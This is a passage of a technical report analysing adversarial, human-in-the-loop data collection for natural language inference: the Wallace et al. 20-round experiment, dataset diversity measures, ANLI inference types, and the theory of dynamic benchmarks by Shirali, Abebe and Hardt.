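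If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they would have concluded that standard collection was better. The ranking may change at a different point in other projects. Four rounds here produced about 220 hypotheses per passage, many times more than *Adversarial NLI* collected per passage in three much larger rounds. The change may depend on the number of examples per passage, the total number of examples or how many times the researchers retrain the target. All three increased together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

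### Why the fooling rate fell

Writers in the dynamic arm fooled their target less often as the rounds went on. By itself, this decline could mean that the target was improving or that the writers were getting bored. It also meant fewer bonuses, which might have discouraged the writers.

The fooling rate depends on what people write and on how the target handles it. Suppose the verified hypotheses in round t fall into several kinds, such as counting and dates. If wₜ(k) is the share of kind k and eₜ(k) is the target's error rate on that kind, then

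fooling rate in round t = sum over k of wₜ(k) · eₜ(k).

In the static arm, the fooling rate can change only by chance or because the writers change what they write. In the dynamic arm, retraining changes the model's error rates, and the writers respond by changing the mix of examples they write.

Writers can improve even as their success rate falls. In a hypothetical round, half of the hypotheses require counting, and the target model errs on 40% of those and 10% of the rest, so the fooling rate is 25%. Retraining then reduces the error rate on counting to 10%. If the writers kept producing the same kinds of sentences, the fooling rate would drop to 10%. Instead, they replace the counting sentences with sentences about dates, where the model errs 30% of the time, and the fooling rate is 20%. This is five points lower than before, but twice what it would have been if the writers hadn't found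 a new weakness.

The expert test is the best evidence that something like this happened in the experiment. It measured the value of the same data that the dynamic arm's target model learned from, and accuracy rose to 84.4% on sentences that the arm's writers had no part in writing. Lazy writers could explain a lower fooling rate, but not that rise in accuracy. Nor were all the late examples easy, since a sentence about Faraday's uncles and aunts fooled the model in the twentieth round.

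Running late examples through the original target, as Dinan and colleagues did with offensive messages, is another way to separate the two explanations.

Only the trend over many rounds is informative in such curves, because two neighbouring rounds can easily differ by four points by chance. If the true fooling rate is 20%, the measured rate in a round of 550 independent hypotheses has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because hypotheses by the same writer tend to succeed or fail together.

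### Equal rounds and equal spending

Dynamic examples cost about twice as much as standard ones. Nie and colleagues had reasoned that collecting data without a model is probably cheaper because adversarial examples need verification, and they left the trade-off between cost and time to later work. In this experiment, however, people verified the examples in all three arms, so the need for verification does not explain the difference.

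The higher rejection rate explains only a little of the extra cost of dynamic data. At rejection rates of 30% for standard examples and 37% for dynamic ones, a project would need about 143 standard hypotheses or 159 dynamic ones to get 100 usable examples, a difference of 11%. Most of the extra money presumably went to bonuses and to the longer time it takes to find a model error. For a project that skips verification of standard data, as many do, dynamic examples could cost more than twice as much as standard ones.

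Comparing the arms after the same number of rounds therefore gives the dynamic arm about twice the budget. The table below compares them at equal spending, measured in units of the cost of one standard round. This comparison assumes that more data of either kind does not lower accuracy.

| Budget | Standard rounds | Dynamic rounds | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Standard |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | Standard |
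| 20 | 20 | 10 | Depends on how early the dynamic arm improved |
| 40 | 40 (not run) | 20 | Probably dynamic |

The first two rows follow from standard data's lead after four rounds. A budget of eight buys eight rounds of standard data, which should be at least as good as four, and four rounds of standard data already beat four rounds of dynamic data. So standard collection remains the better use of the budget for at least twice as long as in a comparison by rounds.

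The third row is harder to settle because Wallace and colleagues plot the accuracy after each round but do not list the values. The dynamic arm wins at this budget if it passed 78.9% within ten rounds. If its accuracy rose in a straight line from round 4 to 84.4% in round 20, it would have needed at least 75.6% in round 4 to reach 78.9% by round 10. Learning curves usually rise faster at the beginning, and if this one did, a lower accuracy in round 4 would have been enough.

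For the largest budget, the standard arm would have to gain another 5.5 points between rounds 20 and 40 to catch up, cutting its errors by 26% with twice the data. If each doubling of the data had this effect, accuracy would have risen from about 71.5% to 78.9% between rounds 10 and 20. A curve that gained more than seven points in its second half would not have levelled off, so standard data would very likely still have been behind after 20 more rounds of the same kind of writing. This extrapolation is fairly safe.

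The adversarial writers also had a model to fool and could earn bonuses for verified errors, which gave them a financial reason to think harder. The experiment had no group of standard writers with the same budget per example and instructions to avoid facts that others had already used. Such a group might have continued to improve for longer, and it would have shown how much of the adversarial advantage requires a model.

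It might also be sensible to start with standard collection and switch to dynamic collection when accuracy stops rising. Replacing the first four of 20 dynamic rounds with standard ones would reduce the cost by a tenth, from 40 units to 36, and would use each method at the stage where it did best. None of the three arms switched methods, so the experiment didn't test whether the combination works as well as the separate curves suggest.

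### A different network and different tests

The writers tried to fool RoBERTa, and the researchers then trained RoBERTa on the resulting data. Dynamic data might therefore have helped only by correcting weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. To check this, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, another pretrained model, which the writers had not tried to fool. It reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static adversarial data and 85.8% with dynamic data.

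| Training data after 20 rounds | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 78.9% (derived) | 83.1% |
| Static adversarial | between the other two | 84.6% |
| Dynamic adversarial | 84.4% | 85.8% |

The three methods rank in the same order with ALBERT, so the advantage of dynamic data carries over to another network, but it is smaller. Dynamic data gave ALBERT 2.7 points more than standard data, about half of RoBERTa's gain. It reduced ALBERT's errors by 16%, compared with 26% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa probably gained more partly because dynamic data corrected weaknesses that ALBERT does not share.

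The ALBERT results also help separate the effect of having a target model from the effect of retraining it, which the main comparison combines. A fixed target accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point gain, and retraining accounts for the other 1.2. A team that couldn't easily replace its model between rounds would still have kept more than half of the benefit, at least with this network.

Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT helped about as much as switching from standard to dynamic data. With standard data, ALBERT scored about 4.2 points higher than RoBERTa, while dynamic data improved RoBERTa by about 5.5 points. With dynamic data, ALBERT's lead was only 1.4 points. The two improvements evidently overlap, so someone who already has the stronger model should expect less from the more expensive dynamic data.

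The researchers then tried two tests with other premises: HANS, which tests for syntactic shortcuts, and the mismatched part of MultiNLI, whose examples come from genres absent from the MultiNLI training set. None of the three datasets improved accuracy on either test.

After 20 rounds of dynamic collection, the model was better at judging new statements about the ten passages. The most important limit on this result is that there is no evidence the model was better at inference about anything else. It may have improved partly by learning facts from the passages. A model trained on 1,100 statements about one family can learn that James Faraday had nine siblings and use this fact to judge later statements, without getting better at counting siblings in general. Dynamic writers could then have helped just by mentioning more of what each passage contains.

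The negative result doesn't rule out broader benefits from a larger project. The model had already learned from hundreds of thousands of NLI examples, so adding hypotheses about only ten paragraphs, however they are written, may not change how it handles photo captions or telephone conversations. HANS and MultiNLI are also little help in choosing the best method, because none of the three improved performance on them. A fairer test of transfer would use new paragraphs of the same kind, with hypotheses by the same experts. If dynamic data had taught the model to count, compare dates or follow family relations, the improvement should appear there first.

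### How certain the ranking is

Wallace and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the difference between models could be luck, and found the dynamic arm's advantage over the standard arm statistically significant. The test suits this situation because both models answer the same questions. Examples that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better, so it uses only the rest. If b is the number of examples that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

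(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the two models are equally good, b and c should be about the same, and a test statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

On an imaginary test of 1,000 examples, a lead of 5.5 points means that b exceeds c by 55. If the models disagree on 155 examples, then b = 105, c = 50 and the statistic is 55²/155 = 19.5, far above the threshold. With 100 disagreements, a lead of 1.2 points, like the one that retraining gave ALBERT over a fixed target, would give a statistic of 12²/100 = 1.4, which chance could easily produce. On a test of this size, the evidence that adversarial data beats standard data in the long run would be much stronger than the evidence that a changing target beats a fixed one.

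McNemar's test accounts only for chance in the selection of test examples and treats the two trained models as fixed. Fine-tuning RoBERTa again on the same data with another random seed would change the score somewhat, and repeating all 20 rounds with new writers would probably change it more. The researchers ran each arm once, with different people in each. An especially inventive writer in the dynamic arm, or a few people who found a formula early in the standard arm, could have affected everything that came later. Such effects can compound in the dynamic arm, because what people write in one round determines the target that others face in the next.

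Each method was run only once, so the variation between runs of the same method is unknown. Each round's training set contains all the earlier ones, so a lead that lasts for many rounds is weaker evidence than it would be if the rounds were independent.

The ten passages cause a related problem. The test also assumes that its examples are independent, but a model that has learned the dates in the Faraday paragraph will get several of the test sentences about Faraday right together. Statisticians estimate the effect of such grouping by dividing the number of examples by

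1 + (m − 1) · r,

where m is the number of examples per passage and r measures how similar the results are within a passage. In the imaginary test, m is 100. Even a small r of 0.05 gives 1 + 99 · 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 examples are worth about 168 independent ones. The statistic of 19.5 shrinks to 3.3 and is no longer significant.

These numbers are not from the experiment itself, and whether the correction is needed depends on the claim. The ordinary McNemar test is reasonable for a claim about these ten passages alone. For conclusions about other paragraphs, the sample size is in effect ten, and results for each passage would be more useful than a single total. If the dynamic model did better on nine of the ten passages, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, but for eight of the ten the figure is 11%.

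Some evidence still supports the ranking. The difference is large for RoBERTa, ALBERT produced the same order, and the early lead of standard data matches what a separate randomized study found. The experiment still needs a second run, though it would not have to be much larger. Two or three independent groups of writers per arm, working on twenty or thirty passages with some held back for testing, would address most of these objections even if each group wrote fewer rounds.

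### What happened to the data and the result

As of December 2026, no one was known to have repeated the experiment. Researchers have cited it and reused its data, but without testing its ranking of the three methods.

Later papers cite the experiment for different findings. In its survey of earlier work, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) lists it among experiments showing that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness. That fits the first four rounds and the results on HANS and MultiNLI, but not the expert test after 20 rounds. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), about a German hate speech dataset, cites the experiment for the finding that dynamic collection leads to more varied datasets. The paper presents this as a general property of the method, although the evidence it cites comes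 from one run on ten English passages.

The data is freely available. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, links to the original repository. This copy, *dadc-limit-nli* (2023), dates from February 2023 and belongs to tasksource, a project that converts existing datasets to a common format. In *tasksource*, Sileo (2023) describes the wider collection of more than 500 English tasks and trains a single model on all of them. In January 2023, an early version of the model ranked first among 3,574 models of its size on an outside evaluation of 36 tasks. The 20-round data is a small part of the training data, and its contribution to the ranking is unknown because Sileo does not train a comparison model without it or compare the three arms.

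tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli*, a later model from the same project, scores 69% on this dataset after training on it along with many others, which gives some idea of how difficult the examples are. Always answering "not entailed" would score between 55% and 59% if the labels are in the same proportions as in the original collection. The model scores 87% on MultiNLI and, after rounding, 100% on HANS. The 69% cannot be compared with the 84.4% in the original experiment, because it is unclear from the model's description which of the collected examples it was tested on or which arm they came from.

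## How the written examples change as the target changes

After 20 rounds, writing against a changing target had produced the best training data. The proposed reason is that as the target is retrained, old tricks stop earning bonuses, so writers have to look for new ones. If so, the examples should show this change. Wallace and colleagues compared the hypotheses from all three arms, and a separate study tracked the kinds of inference people used in each round of *Adversarial NLI*.

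### Why a trick stops paying

A writer in either adversarial arm who cared only about bonuses would choose the kind of sentence, k, with the highest

expected bonus per minute = b · e(k) · v(k) / m(k),

where b is the bonus, e(k) the target's error rate on that kind, v(k) the chance that verifiers confirm the label, and m(k) the minutes it takes to write one. Against a fixed target, none of these changes much. If sentences about the number of siblings pay best in round 1, they probably still pay best in round 20. Retraining lowers e(k) for the kinds that people have just written, and something else becomes the best choice. Each round took about 24 hours, so a trick could stop working overnight.

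Writers saw the target model's prediction after each attempt, so they could repeat what worked and drop what didn't without having to calculate anything. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, describe the same process, in which writers explore and then converge on whatever the current target handles badly.

The fooling rate in the static arm stayed roughly level for 20 rounds, as one would expect if nobody fixed the target's weaknesses. But the rate should have risen if writers had also been settling on the tricks that worked best. Perhaps it didn't because 104 people wrote for this arm, and each newcomer had to find those tricks for themselves.

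### Repetition

The dynamic arm ended with the fewest verified hypotheses (6,911), so Wallace and colleagues randomly cut the other two datasets to that size before measuring them.

| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Unique word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the nearest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
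| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed share of high-overlap examples | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The dynamic data has the most unique words and word pairs, but this is weak evidence that it is more varied, because its hypotheses are also the longest and longer texts contain more distinct words. The dynamic dataset has about 84,000 words, 20% more than the standard one. As a rule of thumb, a text's vocabulary grows with the square root of its length, so a text 20% longer should have about 10% more distinct words even if the writers are no more inventive. The actual increase was about 8%. The number of distinct word pairs should grow faster than the number of distinct words, and it increased by 10%.

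Similarity to the nearest other example is more informative. For each hypothesis, the researchers found the most similar other hypothesis in the same dataset, then averaged these similarities. They measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short runs of words two sentences share. Identical sentences score 100. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words in context, gave a similar pattern.

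By this measure, only the dynamic data is less repetitive than the standard data. The static data is slightly more repetitive, even though it has a larger vocabulary and longer sentences. Writers who reuse templates would produce this combination, because swapping the nouns in a sentence adds new words but little variety. But the difference between static and standard data is small, so it is safer to conclude only that a fixed target did not reduce repetition.

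### Complexity

Dynamic hypotheses are on average two words longer than standard ones. The difference in reading level is mostly a consequence of this. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 · words per sentence + 11.8 · syllables per word − 15.59.

Two extra words raise the grade by 0.78, which is most of the difference between 4.9 and 5.9. The words themselves are hardly longer.

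The Yngve score measures a sentence's syntactic complexity. A parser represents the sentence as a tree that branches into phrases and then words, and the score is the average number of left-hand branches between the top of the tree and each word. It is low for "James rented rooms that were crowded", where each new phrase follows the last. It is higher for "The rooms that James rented were crowded", where a long subject comes before the main verb.

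Average complexity is fairly close across the three arms, but over time it rose in the dynamic arm and stayed about the same in the standard and static arms. Wallace and colleagues ran all three arms in parallel at the same time of day, so a general change in the workforce is an unlikely explanation. The same people may have written more elaborate sentences once simple ones stopped fooling the model, or people who preferred simple sentences may have left as bonuses became rarer. Comparing each writer's early and late hypotheses would show which happened.

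Dynamic data scored significantly higher than static data on all three complexity measures and significantly lower on similarity. But the tests assume that the hypotheses are independent, and the 121 workers in the dynamic arm wrote an average of 57 each. A few prolific workers with a wordy style could account for part of the difference.

A more complicated sentence is not necessarily a better test of inference. In round 20, a writer fooled the dynamic target with "The transmission due to the vibration can be attenuated with distances." This is true of sound in general, but the paragraph about sound never mentions it. A longer, 17-word sentence about a public health meeting in October 1900 did not fool the target.

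### Clues to the label

Wallace and colleagues also ran the hypothesis-only test on each dataset, with RoBERTa as the classifier. Accuracy was about six points lower on both adversarial datasets than on the standard one. Having a target apparently removed some of the clues, but retraining it removed no more, probably because the original target had already learned the most familiar clues from SNLI and MultiNLI. For example, the target tends to label a false sentence correctly if it contains "not", so the writer earns nothing for that sentence in any round.

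Part of the difference may come from the balance of labels. Non-entailed examples make up 58.5% of the standard data, 56.3% of the static data and 54.6% of the dynamic data, so always guessing "not entailed" works best on the standard data. This could account for up to 3.9 points of the 5.7-point difference between the standard and dynamic data. The model may also have memorized facts about the ten passages, and such facts are not artifacts in the usual sense.

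The last row of the table gives the share of entailed examples among hypotheses with more than 90% word overlap with the premise. It tracks another shortcut, assuming that a hypothesis made up of words from the premise must be true. These shares understate the improvement because the overall share of entailed examples also rises, from 41.5% in the standard data to 43.7% in the static data and 45.4% in the dynamic data. High overlap raises the chance of entailment by 12.7 points in the standard data, 5.5 in the static data and only 1.9 in the dynamic data, where it is almost useless as a clue. Even so, dynamic data did not improve accuracy on HANS, which tests for this shortcut.

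### Types of inference in *Adversarial NLI*

Williams and colleagues had a linguist annotate all 3,200 development examples from *Adversarial NLI* using 40 types of inference, because word counts and parse trees show little about what a reader has to work out. The annotation took several hundred hours. The linguist marked a type only if a person would need it to reach the right label. An example could have several types, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

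| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only (derived) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (dates, ages, counting) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | about 40% | 0.68 |
| Basic (word meaning, negation, comparison) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | about 42% | 0.45 |
| Reference (who or what is meant) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | about 33% | 0.27 |
| Tricky (word order, implication, wordplay) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | about 26% | 0.25 |
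| Reasoning (outside facts, plausibility) | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | about 73% | 0.16 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well a second linguist agreed with the first on 200 examples. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The numerical labels are fairly reliable, but agreement on the reasoning labels is only a little better than chance.

The share of numerical examples had halved by round 3. This fits the incentive explanation, because writers fooled the first target with dates and ages, and the researchers trained later targets on those examples. But the drop may also reflect the new kinds of passages introduced in round 3. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 72% of the passages in round 1, 73% in round 2 and 42% in round 3. Fiction, for example, has few dates to ask about, and only 3.5% of the examples based on it are numerical.

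The published figures make it possible to separate the two effects. Of all 2,200 examples based on Wikipedia, 39.7% are numerical, or about 873. Rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia and contributed 793 of these. That leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, so the numerical share did not fall in round 3 among examples based on Wikipedia.

Numerical tricks became less successful over the rounds, but so did other tricks. Multiplying the share of examples that use numerical tricks by the verified error rate on Wikipedia passages gives about 7.5 numerical errors per 100 examples in round 1, 3.1 in round 2 and 2.8 in round 3. If writers had abandoned numbers for something that worked better, that share should have fallen too. They may have moved to harder numerical problems instead. Between the first two rounds, dates fell from 27.4% to 24.3% of examples, while ages and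 counting became slightly more common, but these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Basic inferences are better evidence of a shift. Their share rose by almost ten percentage points between the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia, and negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8%. However, the target also changed from BERT to RoBERTa between those rounds, so writers may have been responding more to the new model than to the retraining. Negation rose again in round 3, to 15.8%, but 22% of the passages in that round contained negation words, up from 3%.

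#### The disputed figure for round 3

The original *Adversarial NLI* paper, using a sample of 500 examples per round, puts numerical inference in round 3 at 10% in its table but 17% in its text. The table's average over the three rounds is 27%, which fits 10%, since 17% would make it 29%. Later labels for the whole development set fit 17% better. Their figures for rounds 1 and 2 are three to seven points above the original ones, and their 20.3% for round 3 is about three points above 17% but ten above 10%. The text and table also differ on lexical inference in round 3, at 31% and 27%, so they may come from different versions of the labels. The 20.3% is the best figure to use because it covers every example in the development set.

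#### What still defeated the models

In the 2022 version of their study, Williams and colleagues tested five models trained on all three rounds. The best, a large ALBERT model, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and 0.56 on tricky ones, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The 2020 version tested different, mostly smaller models and found reference examples hardest, so the difficulty ranking depends on the models.

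Among the common subtypes, the models of that period had the most trouble with outside facts, references to the same person or thing, negation and changes in sentence structure. These subtypes were common in the development sets, so the training data very likely contained many examples of them too. The incentive explanation assumes that retraining removes a weakness soon after writers discover it. If retraining doesn't remove the weakness, the same trick keeps working even as the target changes.

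### Do these differences explain the accuracy?

The dynamic data is less repetitive and more complex than the standard data, and it trained a better model. But two of the measures rule out a simple causal link between variety and the improvement. Static and dynamic data contain about equally strong hypothesis-only clues, so those clues can't explain why dynamic data did better. Reduced repetition also can't explain why static data beat standard data, because static data is just as repetitive.

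The other six measures rank the arms in the same order as accuracy, but this is limited evidence. With only three arms, an unrelated measure has a one in six chance of matching the order, and several of the six largely reflect sentence length. In the first four rounds, standard data was the most useful. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one eventually produces a better model. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the benefit of variety depends on the amount of data.

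The biggest problem with dynamic collection is that it increases variety and difficulty together, because a new kind of sentence is useful to a writer only if the latest target model gets it wrong. If the model improves, it is therefore unclear whether it did so because the examples covered more of the task or because each one corrected an error.

A first test could reuse the three arms' verified hypotheses, about 21,700 in total and all publicly available. Researchers could score each hypothesis by its similarity to the others and by its difficulty, measured as how confidently the original target gets it wrong. They could then train models on subsets that differ only in similarity or only in difficulty, keeping the size, passages, labels and sentence lengths the same. Performance on the expert test would show which property matters more.

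Selecting from existing data can't show what writers would do under different incentives, though. A new experiment could pay for novelty directly, with a bonus for valid sentences that differ from everything people have already submitted about the passage:

| | No novelty bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No target | Standard collection | More variety without a model to fool |
| Fixed target | More difficulty without a reward for variety | Both, without retraining |

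An experiment could give writers a novelty bonus, with either no target model or a fixed one, and compare them with a dynamic group on the same budget. If the writers with no target did as well as the dynamic group, the model would be unnecessary. If only those with a fixed target did, writers would need a model to fool, but researchers would not need to retrain it. Wallace and colleagues propose trying other ways to encourage variety. A novelty bonus would be one of the easiest to add, although verifiers would have to reject sentences that are merely strange.

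## What theory says about continuing for many rounds

The experiment by Wallace and colleagues ran for 20 rounds, the most that Shirali and colleagues knew of when they wrote their theory, and few projects could afford 200. A mathematical argument can cover any number of rounds, but only by leaving out most of what makes writers and networks unreliable. Shirali and colleagues found that a few rounds can help a great deal, but that much further progress after that is not guaranteed.

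### The formal model

The theory starts from a distribution of interest, D, which specifies how often each possible example occurs. A true classifier, f, gives every example its correct label. The starting data, D₀, resemble data from standard collection, so some kinds of examples may be rare or missing.

The learner is good but imperfect. Whatever data it receives, it finds a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of them. The writers are perfect: they look at a classifier and return exactly the examples in D that it gets wrong. There is also no limit on the amount of data. Round t then has three steps:

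1. The learner trains a classifier hₜ on the current data Dₜ, with an error of at most ε.
2. The writers return a batch Wₜ, which is D restricted to the examples where hₜ(x) ≠ f(x).
3. The next dataset, Dₜ₊₁, mixes D₀, W₀, W₁, …, Wₜ in equal parts.

At the end, all the classifiers label each example by majority vote. The goal is for the vote's error on D to be far below ε. This can be useful even when ε is already small, because a classifier with 95% accuracy can fail badly if the other 5% contains the cases that matter in use.

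The vote is the biggest departure from practice. Dynamic projects normally keep only the latest model.

### Why three classifiers can be enough

Suppose there are ten equally common examples, numbered 1 to 10, and a learner that makes no mistakes on its training data (ε = 0). The starting data contain only examples 1 to 6.

| Classifier | Training data | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 1 to 6 | 7 and 8 |
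| h₁ | 1 to 8 | 9 |
| h₂ | 1 to 9 | 10 |

The first classifier has never seen examples 7 to 10 and happens to get two of them wrong. The writers return those two, so the second classifier gets them right. No example can appear twice in the last column, because a perfect learner never misses an example that the writers have already returned. At least two of the three classifiers are therefore right about each example, so the majority vote is always correct, even though h₂ is still wrong about example 10.

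Without a vote, the guarantee is weaker. Shirali and colleagues prove that with a perfect learner, at most 1/α classifiers in the sequence can have an error above α. For example, at most ten can be wrong on more than 10% of examples, but one of those ten could come very late in the sequence.

An imperfect learner can repeat old mistakes. Suppose the starting data contains 1,000 equally common examples, which are all the examples there are, and h₀ gets 100 of them wrong. The next dataset puts half its weight on the starting data and half on those 100 errors. Each error then has a weight of 0.55%, with 0.05% from the starting data and 0.5% from the writers' batch. If ε = 0.1, the learner may be wrong on 10% of the data by weight, so h₁ can repeat 18 of the 100 errors. Two of the three classifiers are then wrong on these 18 examples, so the majority vote is wrong too.

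### Three rounds, then a floor

In that example, the shared errors are a small fraction of a small fraction, which is why the results involve ε². For three classifiers and equal mixing, Shirali and colleagues prove that

error of the vote ≤ 11ε² + 8εd,

where d measures how much the starting data differ from the distribution of interest. (Precisely, d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two classifiers disagree.) The theorem requires that a perfect classifier exists among those the learner can choose from, and that D₀ contains nothing that never occurs in D. If d is no larger than about ε, the bound is of order ε². Three classifiers need only two batches of adversarial writing between them.

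The 11 comes from the equal mixing. The starting data and each earlier batch make up 1/(t + 1) of Dₜ, so hₜ can be wrong on at most (t + 1)ε of any one of them. With d = 0, the second classifier can repeat up to 2ε of the first one's errors, and the third can repeat up to 3ε of the errors of each of the other two. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are, so its error is at most

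ε · 2ε + ε · 3ε + 2ε · 3ε = 11ε².

At ε = 0.1 this bound is 11%, slightly worse than the first classifier's 10% error. The published bound guarantees an improvement only when ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. The bound is loose, however, because the sum counts the same error allowance more than once. If h₂ repeats 3ε of h₁'s errors, it has no allowance left for repeating h₀'s. Counting each allowance only once lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6% at ε = 0.1.

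Shirali and colleagues prove that more rounds may never eliminate the error. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the batches and votes, there are cases in which the vote's error remains at least ε²/8, or 0.125% at ε = 0.1. The main condition is that the classifiers available to the learner can, between them, label some set of 8/ε² examples (800 here) in every possible way. Another version of the theorem gives a similar floor for much simpler classifiers.

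Their proof constructs such a case. With ε = 0.1, it has 800 equally common examples, and each classifier gets 20 of them wrong:

- h₀ is wrong on examples 1 to 20.
- h₁ is wrong on example 1 and on 21 to 39.
- h₂ is wrong on example 1 and on 40 to 58, and so on.

The writers return example 1 every time, but it is one of 20 errors, so it makes up 5% of every batch. A learner that is allowed to be wrong on 10% of its data can keep getting example 1 wrong.

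After 20 classifiers, the learner can start reusing old ones, because at least one of the 20 has errors that account for no more than 5% of the batches' combined weight. The learner can bring that classifier back with the same mistakes and stay within its error allowance. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting. Since every classifier is wrong about example 1, every possible vote is too, so the error is always at least 1/800, or 0.125%.

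*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* concludes that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. That is true of the power of ε in the bounds, but the constants still allow a large improvement. At ε = 0.1, the error could fall from 6% after three classifiers to 0.2% after thirty without violating either bound. The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a typical project will stall. Hardt's laboratory words the claim more carefully in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which says that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

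### Voting on votes

Shirali and colleagues also study a nested design that can reduce error below order ε². The learner trains three classifiers as before. The writers then supply examples that the combined vote of these three gets wrong, and the learner trains three more classifiers on data that include those examples. After a third group of three, a final vote combines the votes of the three groups. The design requires nine classifiers, which must be trained one after another.

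The nested design reaches an error of order ε³, rather than the ε⁴ that two layers would reach if each squared the error. The first group's vote has an error of order ε². Each classifier in the second group can repeat a fraction of those errors (at most 2ε, 3ε and 4ε, respectively), and all three may repeat the same ones. The second vote can therefore repeat up to a fraction 9ε of the first vote's errors, which adds one factor of ε instead of two.

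The table gives the bounds with their constants, for starting data that match the distribution of interest (d = 0):

| | Formula | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier on the starting data, at most | ε | 10% | 1% |
| Vote of three, at most | 11ε² | 11% | 0.11% |
| Vote after any number of rounds, worst case at least | ε²/8 | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Nested design, at most | 543ε³ | 54.3% | 0.054% |
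| Nested design, worst case at least | ε³/2 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the nested design is worse than guessing between two labels. It beats the published guarantee for three classifiers only when ε is below about 2%. The nested design is certain to beat the worst case for a long ordinary sequence only when 543ε³ is less than ε²/8, which requires an ε below 0.023%. Tighter proofs might improve these numbers, but for now the nested design is of little practical use, and it would also be hard to organize.

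### Examples with no right label

So far, every example has had a correct label that the writers know. Shirali and colleagues also consider a case where a share δ of the distribution has random labels, as a crude stand-in for sentences that people disagree about. Any classifier is wrong on half of these, however long it trains, so they keep appearing in the writers' batches.

Suppose 20% of examples have random labels and ε = 0.1. The first classifier gets half of the randomly labelled examples wrong, which is 10% of all examples. It may also get up to another 10% wrong that do have a right answer. At least half of its errors, and so at least half of the writers' batch, are then randomly labelled. After this batch is mixed equally with the starting data, at least ½ · 20% + ½ · 50% = 35% of the next dataset is randomly labelled.

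With a better learner the problem gets worse. At ε = 0.01, random labels make up at least 91% of the batch and 55% of the next dataset. The cause is the same as in a single round, where a more accurate target raised the mislabelled share of apparent errors. In general, the random share after the first update is at least

δ/2 + ½ · 1/(1 + 2ε/δ).

The second term depends only on the ratio of ε to δ. Even if only 1% of examples have random labels, a learner with an ε of 0.05% has a dataset that is 46% random after one update. Making these examples rarer doesn't reduce their share of the data if the learner's other errors become rarer at the same rate.

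Shirali and colleagues prove that, when δ is larger than ε, the share stays above some constant for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. In the example with 1%, their lower bound for the first 20 rounds is 1/18, or 5.6%. This is probably a large underestimate, but it is still several times the original share. Classifiers trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on examples that do have a right answer.

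The theorem does not include verifiers, and real verifiers would remove many of these examples, though not all. If an example has no right answer, each verifier might in effect choose between two labels at random. Wallace and colleagues required agreement from three out of three verifiers or four out of five. The first three would agree 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, the two extra verifiers would both side with the majority 25% of the time, so the example would pass about 44% of the time overall. Their experiment was probably better protected by keeping examples that the target labeled correctly as well as its errors.

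### Simulated rounds

The proof of the floor shows that a bad sequence of classifiers can occur, not how often it does. To find out, Shirali and colleagues simulated the procedure on two existing datasets, CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and a random 50,000 examples from SNLI. No people took part. The simulation worked like this:

1. Train a small network on the dataset and keep only the examples it gets right, so that a perfect classifier of this design is known to exist.
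2. Train a new network of the same design on these examples.
3. Give more weight to the examples it gets wrong and train another network, then repeat.
4. After each round, measure the error of a vote among all the networks trained so far.

They ran this 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting weights each time. On both datasets, the vote's average error levelled off above zero, even though a perfect solution existed. The SNLI runs fluctuated more from round to round.

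The runs that ended badly also resembled the case constructed in the proof. For each pair of networks, Shirali and colleagues calculated the share of the errors they have in common that the vote also made. A high share means that the networks keep missing the same core of examples, as with example 1 above. On CIFAR-10, the share after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the error after 25 rounds, and on SNLI, the share after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. The vote's own error at those early rounds was a poor predictor on both datasets.

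This last finding conflicts with one of their conclusions. They infer from the roughly constant spread between runs that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad. But the spread would also stay constant if runs kept changing rank, and the weak correlation between early and late errors suggests that many did.

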